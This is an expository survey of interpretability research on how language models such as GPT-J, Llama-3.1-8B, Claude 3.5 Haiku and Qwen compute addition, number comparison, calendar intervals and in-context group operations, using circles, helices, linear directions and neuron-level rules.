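In some layers, patching in a nine-coordinate helix for a + b at the last token worked better than patching in 27 principal components. Twenty of the 448 attention heads produce 84% of the effect of all 448. Eleven of these carry the helices for a and b, five write the helix for the sum to the scores, and four do some of both.

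The MLPs matter more than the heads, and about 1% of their neurons are enough for the model to answer 80% of the prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the input to each of these neurons with a formula built from the helix:

N(a, b) = Σ over t of [c(t)·t + Σ over T of c(T, t)·cos(2π(t − d(T, t))/T)]

Here t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, T takes each of the four periods, and c and d are fitted separately for each neuron. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted ones preserved about 75% of the performance. The neurons depended mainly on a and b separately up to layer 18, and mainly on a + b from layer 19, as expected from the four steps.

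The account also explains why GPT-J's errors are more often ten too low than ten too high. The final scores rise and fall with a period of ten, but they also slope downwards as the numbers get larger, which favours smaller answers.

What's missing is how the model gets from two helices to one. There are many ways to do it. For example, a neuron that squared the sum of two cosines would produce

(cos x + cos y)² = cos²x + cos²y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y)

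This contains the cosine of the sum, along with three terms that other neurons would have to cancel. The experiments show only that the inputs and outputs are represented as circles.

The result is weaker for Llama, where patching in the helix for a + b had less effect. One suggested explanation is that Llama uses additional methods because its neurons are gated, meaning that each multiplies two weighted sums. The helix also covers only numbers below 100, since GPT-J's activations jump to a different region at 100.

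### Many narrow rules

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides research on addition into studies that find algorithms, such as the Clock, and studies that find a "bag of heuristics". The phrase "bag of heuristics" comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), who studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models.

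Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching in Llama3-8B to find a few attention heads that copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, and the MLPs that process them there. A probe could recover the answer from layer 16 onwards. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer correctly. The researchers then mapped which pairs of numbers activated each of these neurons, testing many pairs, and many of the maps showed a simple rule.

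The main example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron adds a little to the score for 158, and together they make it the top answer.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule. This high share is not very surprising, because a match required only that more than 60% of the relevant prompts overlap, and the researchers had chosen the types of rule by looking at the neurons. They got better evidence by removing neurons. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that the rule covers, and by less on other prompts. The researchers also used the rules to predict which neurons a particular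 prompt depends on. Removing those neurons did much more harm than removing the same number of neurons for unrelated rules.

The rules don't apply as reliably as an exact algorithm would. A neuron that responds to even first numbers, for instance, may not activate for some of them. Nikankin and colleagues expected to find fewer relevant neurons for wrong answers, but found slightly more. In total, however, these neurons added less to the right answer's score. The gap was small and came from only 100 prompts.

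They also tracked the rules through the training of Pythia-6.9B. The neurons' final roles developed gradually, and ablating the neurons reduced accuracy even at the earliest stage tested. The gradual development isn't evidence for rules over circles, because the circles in the small transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied also formed gradually.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses separate paths for the rough size of a sum and for its last digit. Researchers at Anthropic traced these paths on 36 + 59, using a dictionary of features as in the character-counting study. On the rough path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate one for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. When asked how it got this answer, Haiku described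 carrying the one, as taught in school.

The features that combine a final 6 with a final 9 work like an entry in an addition table. There is a mathematical reason for such an intermediate step. An ordinary neuron receives a weighted sum of its inputs, so when it first combines two numbers, its input has the form f(a) + g(b). Suppose it is active, with a positive input, for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then

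[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)] > 0

At least one bracket on the right must also be positive, so the neuron is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It therefore can't detect a sum of exactly 5 in one step. GPT-J's neurons have the same limit, which may be why they too need an early stage that reads a and b before a later stage can read the sum.

The team tested the paths by reversing the sign of the features. Reversing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. The pattern isn't exact, though, because reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, where 6 + 6 would predict 92. Reversing the rough features disrupted the estimate of size but didn't affect the last-digit path.

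The same addition features are active in text that contains no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicts the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. Replacing the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is good evidence that the model has a general mechanism for adding last digits. It doesn't show that the digits lie on a circle, since the experiments replaced whole features and never moved an activation between two digits.

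Other models also handle an answer's size and its remainders separately. According to *Close enough?* (2026), *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* found that MLPs use Fourier features with long periods to approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers use features with short periods to compute the remainders. In GPT-J, by contrast, the MLPs do most of both computations.

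*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) examined when the answer appears in GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers. The researchers converted the activations after each layer into token scores, as the model normally does only at the end. For sums of up to 520, the top guesses came closer to the right size at layer 28, but the exact answer began to emerge only around layers 35 to 40. For sums below 100, the exact answer was the top guess by about layer 34. This method can miss a sum that the model has computed but not yet turned into a token. For example, a helix for a + b might not resemble any number token until later layers convert it.

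### Where the two accounts of addition meet

Much of what looks like a narrow rule could be a neuron reading a circle. Suppose a neuron's input is

cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10)

and it is active only above 0.5. It then responds to sums ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a map of its activity would look like a rule about last digits. With a period of 2, a similar neuron responds to odd sums. With a period of 100, centred on 45 and with a threshold of 0.8, it responds to sums from 35 to 55, which looks like a rule about ranges.

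For 37 + 8, all three neurons are active, and the only numbers from 0 to 99 that fit all of them are 35, 45 and 55. The long wave peaks at 45, so the answer is 45. The other two are each off by ten, as are GPT-J's most common errors. In this example, the rules describe what each neuron does, and the circles describe how the neurons combine.

Feucht and colleagues found direct evidence of such an arrangement in Llama-3.1-8B. They used distributed alignment search to trace the step that combines the two numbers to the MLP of layer 18. There they identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, that work on both plain sums and calendar questions. The neurons fall into separate groups, one for each period, and each neuron writes to the circle whose period matches its own pattern of activity. A neuron that follows a rule such as "the sum is odd" is therefore helping to compute a position on the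 circle of period 2.

Feucht and colleagues also changed the angles on these circles to those of a different sum, and the model's answers shifted towards that sum. This is stronger evidence than a map of neuron activity, because the later layers responded to the angles as the account predicts. But the team had to make the circles ten times their normal size, which suggests that the model also relies on information elsewhere. Their probes also found circles with periods of 20 and 50. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix omits these, which could be one reason it fits Llama less well.

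Some of the disagreement remains. Nikankin and colleagues call Fourier features only a partial view, because many of the rules use other features. Haiku's features for sums that begin with 9 or 95 support this view, since a few waves can't describe them. In Llama3-8B, about 45% of the important neurons for each operation are specific to that operation, and the helix explains multiplication and division less well than addition.

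The accounts also differ on whether the model rotates a circle or looks up the result. Both methods would give a last digit of 5 for 6 + 9, but they would differ if the activation for 6 were moved halfway towards the point for 7. A rotation should then put the sum halfway between the points for 5 and 6, while a table with ten entries for each digit should jump from 5 to 6. The experiments on GPT-J, Llama and Haiku used values that correspond to whole numbers, so they can't settle which method the models use.

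### Comparing two numbers along a line

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* examines how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two numbers. The prompt contains one worked example, that the maximum of 12 and 4 is 12, followed by two new numbers whose maximum Qwen must find. Qwen answers correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers.

In layer 13 of Qwen, the activations at the first number lie along a curve. The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for a single direction that controls the comparison. Larger numbers lie further along the direction they found, which they call u, and they fitted the spacing with a logarithm. To test u, they took prompts such as "12 and 61", for which the answer is 61, and moved the activation at "12" along u to where 99 would be. Qwen then answered 12.

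The model answered 12 rather than 99 because the patch changed which number it treated as larger, and later layers then copied that number from the prompt. The experiment therefore separates a number's size, which decides the comparison, from the digits the model writes.

An attention head in layer 14 then copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. After this step, the relevant part of the activation is

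x = v₁ f₁(y₁) + v₂ f₂(y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, f₁ and f₂ are functions that rise with them, and v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions. The two sizes thus span a flat plane, and a straight boundary in that plane separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is. Gurnee and colleagues found the same layout in Haiku for the room left on a line and the length of the next word. Because Qwen copies one number to the other's position, it doesn't need the rotation that Haiku's boundary heads use to match counts with widths.

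The table shows how often a patch made Qwen write the whole predicted answer on 400 test pairs. The columns separate prompts in which the researchers changed the first number from those in which they changed the second.

| Part of the activation replaced | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the first number, layer 13 | 0.3% | not tested |
| Only the direction u at the first number | 94% | not tested |
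| Only v₂ at the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 78.5% |
| The plane of v₁ and v₂, layer 14 | 81% | 94% |
| Everything at the second number, layer 14 | 82.5% | 11.5% |

The 11.5% success rate is low partly because of how answers were scored. Qwen splits numbers into digits, and the patch at the second digit also copies that digit. For example, when the researchers changed 89 to 52 and restored the activation from 89, Qwen could write 59. Counting only the first digit raises the success rate to 98.5%.

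The first row is harder to explain. Replacing the whole activation at the first number almost never produced the predicted answer, even when scored only on the first digit (7%), while replacing only the direction u succeeded 94% of the time. Replacing only u makes the activation encode the size of 99 but leaves everything else as it was for 12, a combination that may never occur naturally. Grant and colleagues showed that such combinations can activate pathways a model doesn't normally use. The 94% success rate therefore shows that u can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much Qwen relies on u in ordinary prompts.

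The neurons that process the plane also support this account. The researchers ranked 37,888 neurons in layers 14 and 15 and picked out 12 that mattered whichever number was changed. Holding these 12 at their original values made the patch to the plane much less effective. Of the six in layer 14, some respond when the numbers lie in a certain range, and others compare the numbers only within such a range. The six in layer 15 combine these results into a comparison that holds for all two-digit numbers. So Qwen, too, has neurons that look like narrow rules, though here they read straight lines instead of circles.

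With three numbers, Qwen still represents each number's size along its own direction. At the second and third numbers, it computes whether the current number is the largest so far, and an attention head in layer 20 uses these results to find the answer. The evidence is weaker here because the patches often failed to change the answer, so the researchers measured how far they shifted the scores.

The study has three stated limits. It covers only quantities with a simple order. The search for directions may find shortcuts that the model doesn't use. And the patches show that the straight directions are sufficient to change the answer, but Qwen might solve the task another way without them.

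Another limit is that the numbers in every test pair differed by more than ten and began with different digits, so a rough estimate of size was enough to compare them. Qwen also compares 45 and 46 correctly, but these patches don't show how. Telling those numbers apart by their positions on a line would require much more precision. Qwen may use the digits for such pairs, as Llama 3 8B's errors suggest that model does.

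### Why addition may need circles when comparison does not

A model must get every digit right to add correctly. A number's rough position on a line isn't enough, but its position on a circle of period 10 gives the last digit directly.

A comparison has only two outcomes, and any scale on which larger numbers lie further along will do. The steps don't even have to be equal. If the scale is logarithmic, as Qwen's seems to be, 61 still lies beyond 12. But adding positions on that scale would give the wrong result for a sum, because

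log 20 + log 30 = log 600 = log 10 + log 60

although 20 + 30 is 50 and 10 + 60 is 70. The direction that serves Qwen for comparison would thus be of little use for addition. Circles have the opposite weakness, since positions on them wrap round and so don't keep the numbers in order.

Results from GPT-J give some evidence that the task explains the difference. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the polynomial, which has no periods, had less than half the helix's effect on addition. It had exactly the same effect as the helix on division by 5 with rounding down, where the answer depends mostly on the size of the number. On telling odd numbers from even ones, by contrast, the circles alone had a slightly larger effect than the helix, though all the effects on that task were small.

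*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports a similar contrast. In its comparison task, patching a single direction in the first layer produced the predicted result 96% of the time. For modular addition, the researchers instead counted periodic waves in the activations. Because the tests differed, the results show that a single direction is enough for comparison but don't rule out that one could also work for addition.

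The studies of GPT-J and Qwen differ in model as well as task. GPT-J reads each number below 100 as one token, while Qwen reads one digit at a time, and their neurons work differently. Researchers would have to run both tasks in the same model, with the same numbers, to separate the effect of the task from that of the model. They would also have to swap the encodings by patching only the line during addition and only the circles during comparison.

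## Does a circle of months mean circular arithmetic?

Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle, but it answers calendar questions by adding in base ten, as it does for plain sums, rather than by moving around the circle. It then converts the total to a month. Feucht and colleagues concluded this by tracing the calculation inside the model. The circle matters later, when the model turns its answer into a word.

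### Two ways to find the month

Engels and colleagues found circles for weekdays and months in language models, which suggested that the models could add months by rotation, an obvious method. Each month is 30 degrees from the next. To find the month six months after August, a model would start at 240 degrees and add 180, reaching 420, or 60 after subtracting a full turn, which is February. Small transformers trained on modular addition calculate in much this way. The method needs no special step at the end of the year, because a full turn leads back to the same month.

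Alternatively, the model could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February. It might still use circles for the addition, but they would have the periods that language models use for ordinary numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 12.

The two methods differ in how they treat some questions with the same answer. One month after January and six months after August are both February, but adding the numbers gives 2 for the first and 14 for the second.

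| Period of the circle | Angle for a sum of 2 | Angle for a sum of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60° | 60° |
| 2 | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 288° |
| 10 | 72° | 144° |
| 20 | 36° | 252° |

If the model rotates a circle of months, both questions lead to the same point. If it adds in base ten, they lead to different points on every circle in the table except the one with period 2. A researcher who can read or copy the model's internal result can therefore tell which method it used.

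### Errors at the end of the year

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. They tested every starting point with every interval up to two full cycles, such as 24 months. For intervals of at most one cycle, the model was right on 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. It did worse over the full range, and nearly all its mistakes were on questions where the answer wraps round to a new year, week or day.

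| Task | Intervals up to one cycle | Intervals up to two cycles | Answers that don't wrap | Answers that wrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 65% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 71% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 71% | 100% | 61% |

(The last two columns cover intervals up to two cycles.)

A model that rotated a circle should be no less accurate on four months after November than on four months after January. Llama is clearly less accurate on questions that pass December. Long intervals explain part of the gap, since an interval of twelve months or more always passes December. But the gap remains when intervals are limited to at most twelve months. Of those 144 questions, 66 stay within the year, and Llama answered all of them correctly. Its accuracy on all 144 was 82%, so it got only about 52 of the other 78 right.

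These errors are evidence against rotation, but they don't establish that the model adds. It might, for example, step through a memorised list that runs from January to December. Llama did even worse when the researchers asked it directly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24, so it doesn't seem to have a reliable general method for remainders.

### Finding 14 inside the model

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate the calculation in the activation at the last token of the question. They searched separately for the starting month, the interval and the answer. In one test, they copied the part identified as holding the starting month from the activation for "six months after October" into the activation for "two months after April". If they had found the right part, the model would answer December, which is two months after October.

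The searches for all the tasks pointed to the MLP in layer 18. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patches that produced the predicted answer. The table shows IIA for the two inputs just before that MLP and for the answer just after it.

| Task | Starting point, before | Interval, before | Answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
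| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. The model had combined the month with the interval, so the researchers could no longer replace the month separately. The inputs to plain sums had low scores, which suggests that Llama has already partly merged them before layer 18.

The team looked for the circle of months at this point in the calculation. A probe found the circle in many layers at the token for the starting month. At the last token, where the model combines its inputs, a circle for the answer did not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25. If the model computed the answer by rotation, that circle should have appeared by layer 18, when the answer could already be patched. However, the probe covered only the five directions with the most variance, so it could have missed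 a circle in other directions.

Copying activations between calendar questions and plain sums gave more direct evidence. When the researchers took the part of the activation that represents the answer to "six months after August" and patched it into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14 (8 + 6). Across all the month questions, the patch produced the expected total more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were too high by 100, such as 114. It never produced a month. Patches from questions with the same answer but different totals, such as 3 and 15 for March, also produced different numbers, as expected if the model adds in base ten.

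The reverse patch also worked. When the team copied the result of 6 + 8 into a month question, the model tended to answer February. These patches produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for each type of calendar question. For months, they did so about as often as the model correctly answers ordinary questions with totals in the same range.

The patches also showed where many of the errors arise. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but when the researchers copied its activation from that question into a sum, the model wrote 30, the correct total. They recovered the correct total in 63% of interventions on month questions that Llama had answered wrongly. In those cases the model had added correctly but made a mistake when converting the total to a month. The researchers didn't study how it makes this conversion.

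Llama thus calculates with circles, but not with the one that its representation of the months suggested. It learned to add ordinary numbers from its training text and can reuse that skill for dates, whereas a small transformer trained only on modular addition has learned no other arithmetic.

### The neurons that add

The model relies heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18 that handle both sums and dates. When Feucht and colleagues silenced them, accuracy fell from 81% to 37% on months and from 92% to 41% on weekdays, for intervals of up to one cycle. When they silenced all the other neurons in that MLP instead, accuracy fell only to 78% on months and 90% on weekdays. Other parts of the model must also contribute, because 37% on months is far above the 8% expected from guessing.

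The neurons also offer a clue to how a model combines two positions on a circle into one, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J. Each of Llama's gated neurons multiplies two weighted sums, the kind of operation a rotation requires. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depends mainly on the starting point and the other mainly on the interval.

In one neuron of period 5, for instance, the first sum is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the interval leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Each of the six neurons with this period adds its own vector to the circle, scaled by how active the neuron is, and together the six vectors point roughly to the right position for the total. This separation between the two numbers appears only in the calendar questions; in plain addition, both halves of every neuron respond to both numbers.

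Two more neurons track whether the total is odd or even. Silencing only these two shifted probability from the correct month to the months on either side of it, as expected from losing the circle of period 2.

Other results support the account less strongly. Even with the circles enlarged tenfold, steering the model to a chosen total worked much better on some questions than on others. It mostly failed on "three months after January" but succeeded on "seven months after January".

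Weekdays are a weaker test because they have no standard numbering. When the team patched weekday questions into sums, the totals were four higher than numbering Monday as 1 would give. When they steered the circles, numbering Saturday as 0 worked best. These numberings don't agree, and the researchers chose both after seeing what worked, which makes a chance match more likely. The neurons clearly matter for weekdays, but how the model numbers the days is unknown. Hours are also a weaker test because the questions already write them as numbers, so it is less surprising that the model adds them. The best evidence for base-ten addition in calendar questions therefore comes from the months.

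All these results come from one model and from questions that count forward. Feucht and colleagues didn't test questions such as "What month is four months before July?"

### Moving along the circle of answers

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) gives the circle a larger role in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers asked the model similar questions about weekdays and months, with intervals from one to seven. They also asked it to count forward in the alphabet and to work out ages, as in "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older."

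They averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve formed a closed loop for weekdays and months but stayed open for letters and ages. They then fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities, which was also a loop for weekdays and months, because a model that answers Friday gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

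The two curves matched closely. The distance between two answers along the activation curve correlated with their distance along the output curve at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between the same activations correlated less strongly, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months.

To test whether the curve affects the output, the team moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they took a straight line instead, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

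They also measured how far the output strayed from the curve of normal outputs. For two sets of probabilities p and q, they used the distance

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when the two sets are identical. The table shows the total along the path, averaged over pairs of answers.

| Task | Following the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
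| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers changed the activations. On the straight path they replaced the whole activation, but on the curved path they replaced only the 64 directions that contained the curve, so the curved path kept more of the original question.

In a second experiment, the team specified an orderly sequence of outputs and let an optimiser search for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. This method doesn't depend on choosing the curve in advance. The path the optimiser found bent towards the fitted curve, scoring 0.77 for weekdays and 0.75 for months on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The straight line scored 0.42 and 0.32.

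### Do the two results conflict?

The results concern different stages of the computation. Wurgaft and colleagues worked at layer 28 of 32 because they wanted a point where the model had finished computing the answer. By then, the circle of answers that Feucht and colleagues could not find at layer 18 had formed. Steering this circle changes a finished answer, so it doesn't show how the model computed that answer. Wurgaft and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that their experiments change the model's outputs directly and don't touch the intermediate steps.

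Steering along the curve was just as orderly for questions about ages as for questions about months, even though working out Bob's age doesn't involve a circle or wrapping around. So orderly steering at layer 28 is not evidence of how the model did the arithmetic.

A real conflict would arise if moving the activation at layer 18 around a circle of period 12 changed the answers in calendar order, because base-ten addition could not then be the whole explanation. The two studies agree, but this isn't independent confirmation because most of the researchers on the first also worked on the second.

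This result is harder to reconcile with that of Gupta and colleagues, who found that the same model's behaviour changes in steps, not smoothly, when an early activation moves around the weekday circle. The choice of layer could explain the difference. Few layers remain after layer 28, so an activation between Monday and Tuesday can divide the probability between them. Earlier in the model, many later layers can still turn an ambiguous day into a definite one. Wurgaft and colleagues also averaged their results over 16 questions, which would smooth out steps that happened at different places for different questions.

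In the same study, one geometry can't have come from how often words occur together in the training text. The team gave Llama sequences of 2,048 nouns. Each sequence came from a random walk over a five-by-five grid with an unrelated noun on each square. The model's activations formed a curved surface that mirrored the grid. Moving along one direction of the surface changed the predicted column and left the row almost unchanged. So Llama can form a structure like this from the prompt alone, and that structure can immediately affect its predictions.

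### Training the circles and not the answers

If Llama uses base-ten circles to calculate, then improving them might improve its answers. Todd and colleagues tried this on the month questions, as they did with the helix for character counts. They extended the intervals to as much as 95 months, with totals up to 96. Llama answered 36.3% of these harder questions correctly.

They trained a small addition to the weights of layer 4 so that the circles in layer 18 became more regular. The target for each starting month and interval was its exact position on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20, scaled and rotated to fit the model's existing circles. The training pulled the average activation for each value towards its target and controlled how widely individual activations spread around that average. It used the month and interval in each question but never the correct answer. All the training questions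 had totals of 24 or less.

Accuracy rose to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% for the best version trained in the ordinary way, on correct answers. Both figures are the best of many configurations. When the team chose the settings by their performance on totals from 25 to 36, both methods reached 62.8%. The table compares the two kinds of training with the same small addition to the same layer.

| Version | All totals | 2–24 (trained) | 25–48 | 49–96 |
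|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.3% | 79.0% | 22.9% | 27.4% |
| Trained on answers | 54.3% | 100% | 68.2% | 30.7% |
| Trained on circles | 73.3% | 96.8% | 66.9% | 67.9% |

The difference is greatest for the totals furthest from the training range, where training on circles more than doubled the accuracy and training on answers barely helped. We would expect this if regular circles support a general method of addition, since the same circles are used for 14 and for 94.

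Todd and colleagues then copied the more regular circles from the trained model into the original one, leaving everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, and copying random directions had just as little effect. When they copied the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most, they recovered most of the improvement. So training on the circles also changed something outside them, and that change accounts for most of the gain. The irregular shape of the original circles did not by itself cause the errors.

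It is also unclear why training on answers helped only when the researchers changed one of roughly the first 15 layers. If the model usually gets the total right and then fails to convert it, training the layers after layer 18 should help. Perhaps the later layers can convert a large total only when it arrives in a particular form, which depends on earlier layers. In that case, some of the 63% of wrongly answered questions with a recoverable total would not be failures of the conversion alone, because a total can be clear enough for a plain sum to use and still not suit the step that produces a month.

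### When the question doesn't state the interval

In all these questions, the prompt gives the interval directly. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, made the model infer it. A typical prompt mentions a conference between January 13 and July 13, adds that this is the same time as between August 13 and, and stops there. The model has to find that January to July is six months and count six months on from August to reach February. With A, B and C for the three months, the answer is

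D = C + (B − A), modulo 12

The team tested every combination of three months in ten versions of the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right month first 62% of the time and in its top three 85% of the time. The team used the top-three score for most of the experiments. Guessing among the months would get 25% on that score.

The interval depends on A and B together, so the researchers needed to separate their joint effect from the effect of each month alone. They averaged the last token's activation over all values of C, and then subtracted the overall average and the separate effects of A and B:

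h(A, B) = average over C − overall average − h(A) − h(B)

Suppose there were only two months, and one coordinate of the activation was 1 when A and B were the same and 0 when they differed. The coordinate would average 0.5 for either value of A, so A alone would have no effect, and neither would B. The joint term would be +0.5 for matching months and −0.5 for different ones, and would contain all the information about whether they match. The researchers calculated such a term for each pair of months and another for all three.

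In the middle layers, each pair's joint term was arranged largely by the difference between its two months, although the task requires only B − A. Removing the term for A and B in layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the term for B and C or the term for C and A had little effect. The control experiments suggest that this kind of order can arise merely because two months occur in the same text. The used and unused terms come from the same prompts and look alike, which makes this a particularly clear example of structure that the model doesn't use.

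Around layers 17 and 18, the model moved from the interval to the answer. The term for all three months became ordered by D, and from then on removing it did the most damage. This order disappeared when the prompt included the three months but not the task. Removing the term for A and B at layer 15 prevented the three-month term from forming later, which suggests that the model uses the interval to build the answer.

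Arora and colleagues then replaced the average activation for one interval with that for an interval four months longer, which moved the model towards an answer four months later. This worked best in layers 15 to 17, and a similar change to the answer's term worked from layer 18 onwards. When they replaced the term for two months with the term for two hours from a prompt about clock times, the model still completed the month task. The model therefore seems to represent the length of an interval in much the same way whether it is counting months or hours.

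Keeping only the overall average and the three-month term after layer 17 made the model more accurate. The researchers suggest that some of the removed information interferes with the last few layers. They found the same broad sequence, from interval to answer, in seven models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, though the change was more gradual in the Gemma models. The sequence therefore has wider support than the base-ten account, whose evidence comes only from Llama-3.1-8B.

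Both studies place the key step in Llama near layer 18, but they may not describe the same arithmetic. Arora and colleagues measured order by the answer modulo 12. A perfect score on that measure would require totals of 2 and 14 to share a point, whereas base-ten addition puts them at different points on most of its circles. The measure rose sharply at layer 18, but base-ten totals could still produce a partial match because most of them fall within a single year. Llama may also use another method when it has to infer the interval. Patching the result from one of these prompts into a plain sum, as Feucht and colleagues did with theirs, would help decide between these explanations. If the model has added in base ten, patching from a prompt that gives January to July, followed by August, should make it write 14.

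## When do models reason by rule instead of by position?

Models tend to reason by position when the items in a problem are familiar, and by rule when the problem gives its symbols new meanings. A model reasoning by position stores each item at a place in its activations and compares the places, as Qwen does when it finds the larger of two numbers. A model reasoning by rule combines relations stated in the prompt. School algebra requires reasoning by rule because its letters have no fixed values.

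### Algebra with symbols that change their meaning

In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on group operations using symbols with no fixed meaning, unlike those in the small models described earlier. For each training sequence, they chose one or more groups and randomly assigned each element to one of 16 symbols. Some groups worked like addition modulo a number from 3 to 10, and others consisted of the rotations and reflections of a triangle, square or pentagon. The sequence listed 200 facts such as "mp = t", meaning that combining m with p gives t. Because m might stand for a quarter turn in one sequence and no turn in the next, its embedding couldn't store which element it stood for.

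The model became nearly perfect once it had seen enough facts, with larger groups requiring more. After 200 facts, however, about 90% of questions can be answered by finding the same fact, or the same fact with its two symbols swapped, earlier in the text. The researchers therefore also tested questions for which neither version had appeared. The model was still nearly perfect on these when the sequence was long enough, and also on groups of eight elements that it had never seen in training.

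Five proposed strategies could produce the right answers. In the examples below, k, m, p and t stand for turning a square by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, though the model sees only the letters. The last column gives the model's accuracy on sequences of 50 facts built to suit each strategy.

| Strategy | Facts in the prompt | Conclusion | Hard cases it can solve | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
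| Copying | mp = t | mp = t | none, by design | 100% |
| Swapping the order | pm = t | mp = t | none, by design | 98% |
| Recognising the identity | kt = t | k changes nothing, so kp = p | 28.7% | 99% |
| Ruling out answers | mk = m, mm = p, mt = k | mp can't be m, p or k, so it is t | 39.1% | 97% |
| Associativity | tt = p, mt = k, kt = t | mp = m(tt) = (mt)t = kt = t | 16.9% | 60.2% |

Ruling out answers works because of the cancellation law. If mp and mm were equal, cancelling m would give p = m, so m must give a different result with each element. Three of the group's four elements are already taken, so only one is left. People use the same kind of elimination in Sudoku. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) studied a transformer trained on Sudoku solutions and found neurons that each detect when one particular cell has only one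 possible digit left.

Together the strategies can solve 84.7% of the hard cases, averaged over sequences of different lengths, and the model solves 87.3%. These similar figures don't show that the model solves the same cases in the same way. Associativity accounts for 16.9 points of the 84.7%, but the model correctly answers only about 60% of the problems designed to test associativity, so something else must contribute to its score. The model might, for instance, rule out most of the answers and guess among the rest.

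Associativity is the only one of the five strategies that requires chaining several facts, and the model learned it last. Todd and colleagues also trained versions that varied in width, number of layers and number of heads. Among those wide enough to learn the task, accuracy on associativity ranged from 52% to 88%, and extra layers didn't reliably help.

### How the model copies and eliminates

To find the attention heads responsible for copying, the researchers patched each head's output from a prompt that contained the needed fact into one that didn't. They measured the indirect effect, which is how much the patch raises the probability of the right answer. One head in the last layer had an indirect effect of 0.91, and no other head exceeded 0.08. When the fact appeared in swapped order, the same head was again the only important one, with an effect of 0.48.

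This head does not itself check whether a symbol is correct. It favours the symbol it attends to more than 97% of the time, even when that symbol is wrong. When the researchers inserted a false fact alongside the true one, the head raised the scores of both answers. Swapping the order is always valid in modular addition, but not always in a group that includes reflections, where mp and pm can differ.

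The model uses two attention heads to recognise the identity. For the question "kp =", one head raises the scores of both k and p. The copying head attends to earlier facts that show k is the identity and lowers its score, leaving p as the answer. The team also found a direction in the last layer's attention output that separates questions containing the identity from all others. When they steered the model along this direction on a question without the identity, it favoured both symbols in the question about equally. Adding a false fact that made one symbol look like the identity then made the model favour the other.

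To answer by elimination, the model needs a set of candidates and a set of excluded answers. The researchers trained a 16-dimensional subspace to capture the candidates and copied it between prompts. If one prompt has the candidates k, m, p and t, and the other excludes k, m and p, the combination should give t. The model gave the predicted answer 99.8% of the time. A similar subspace captured the excluded answers.

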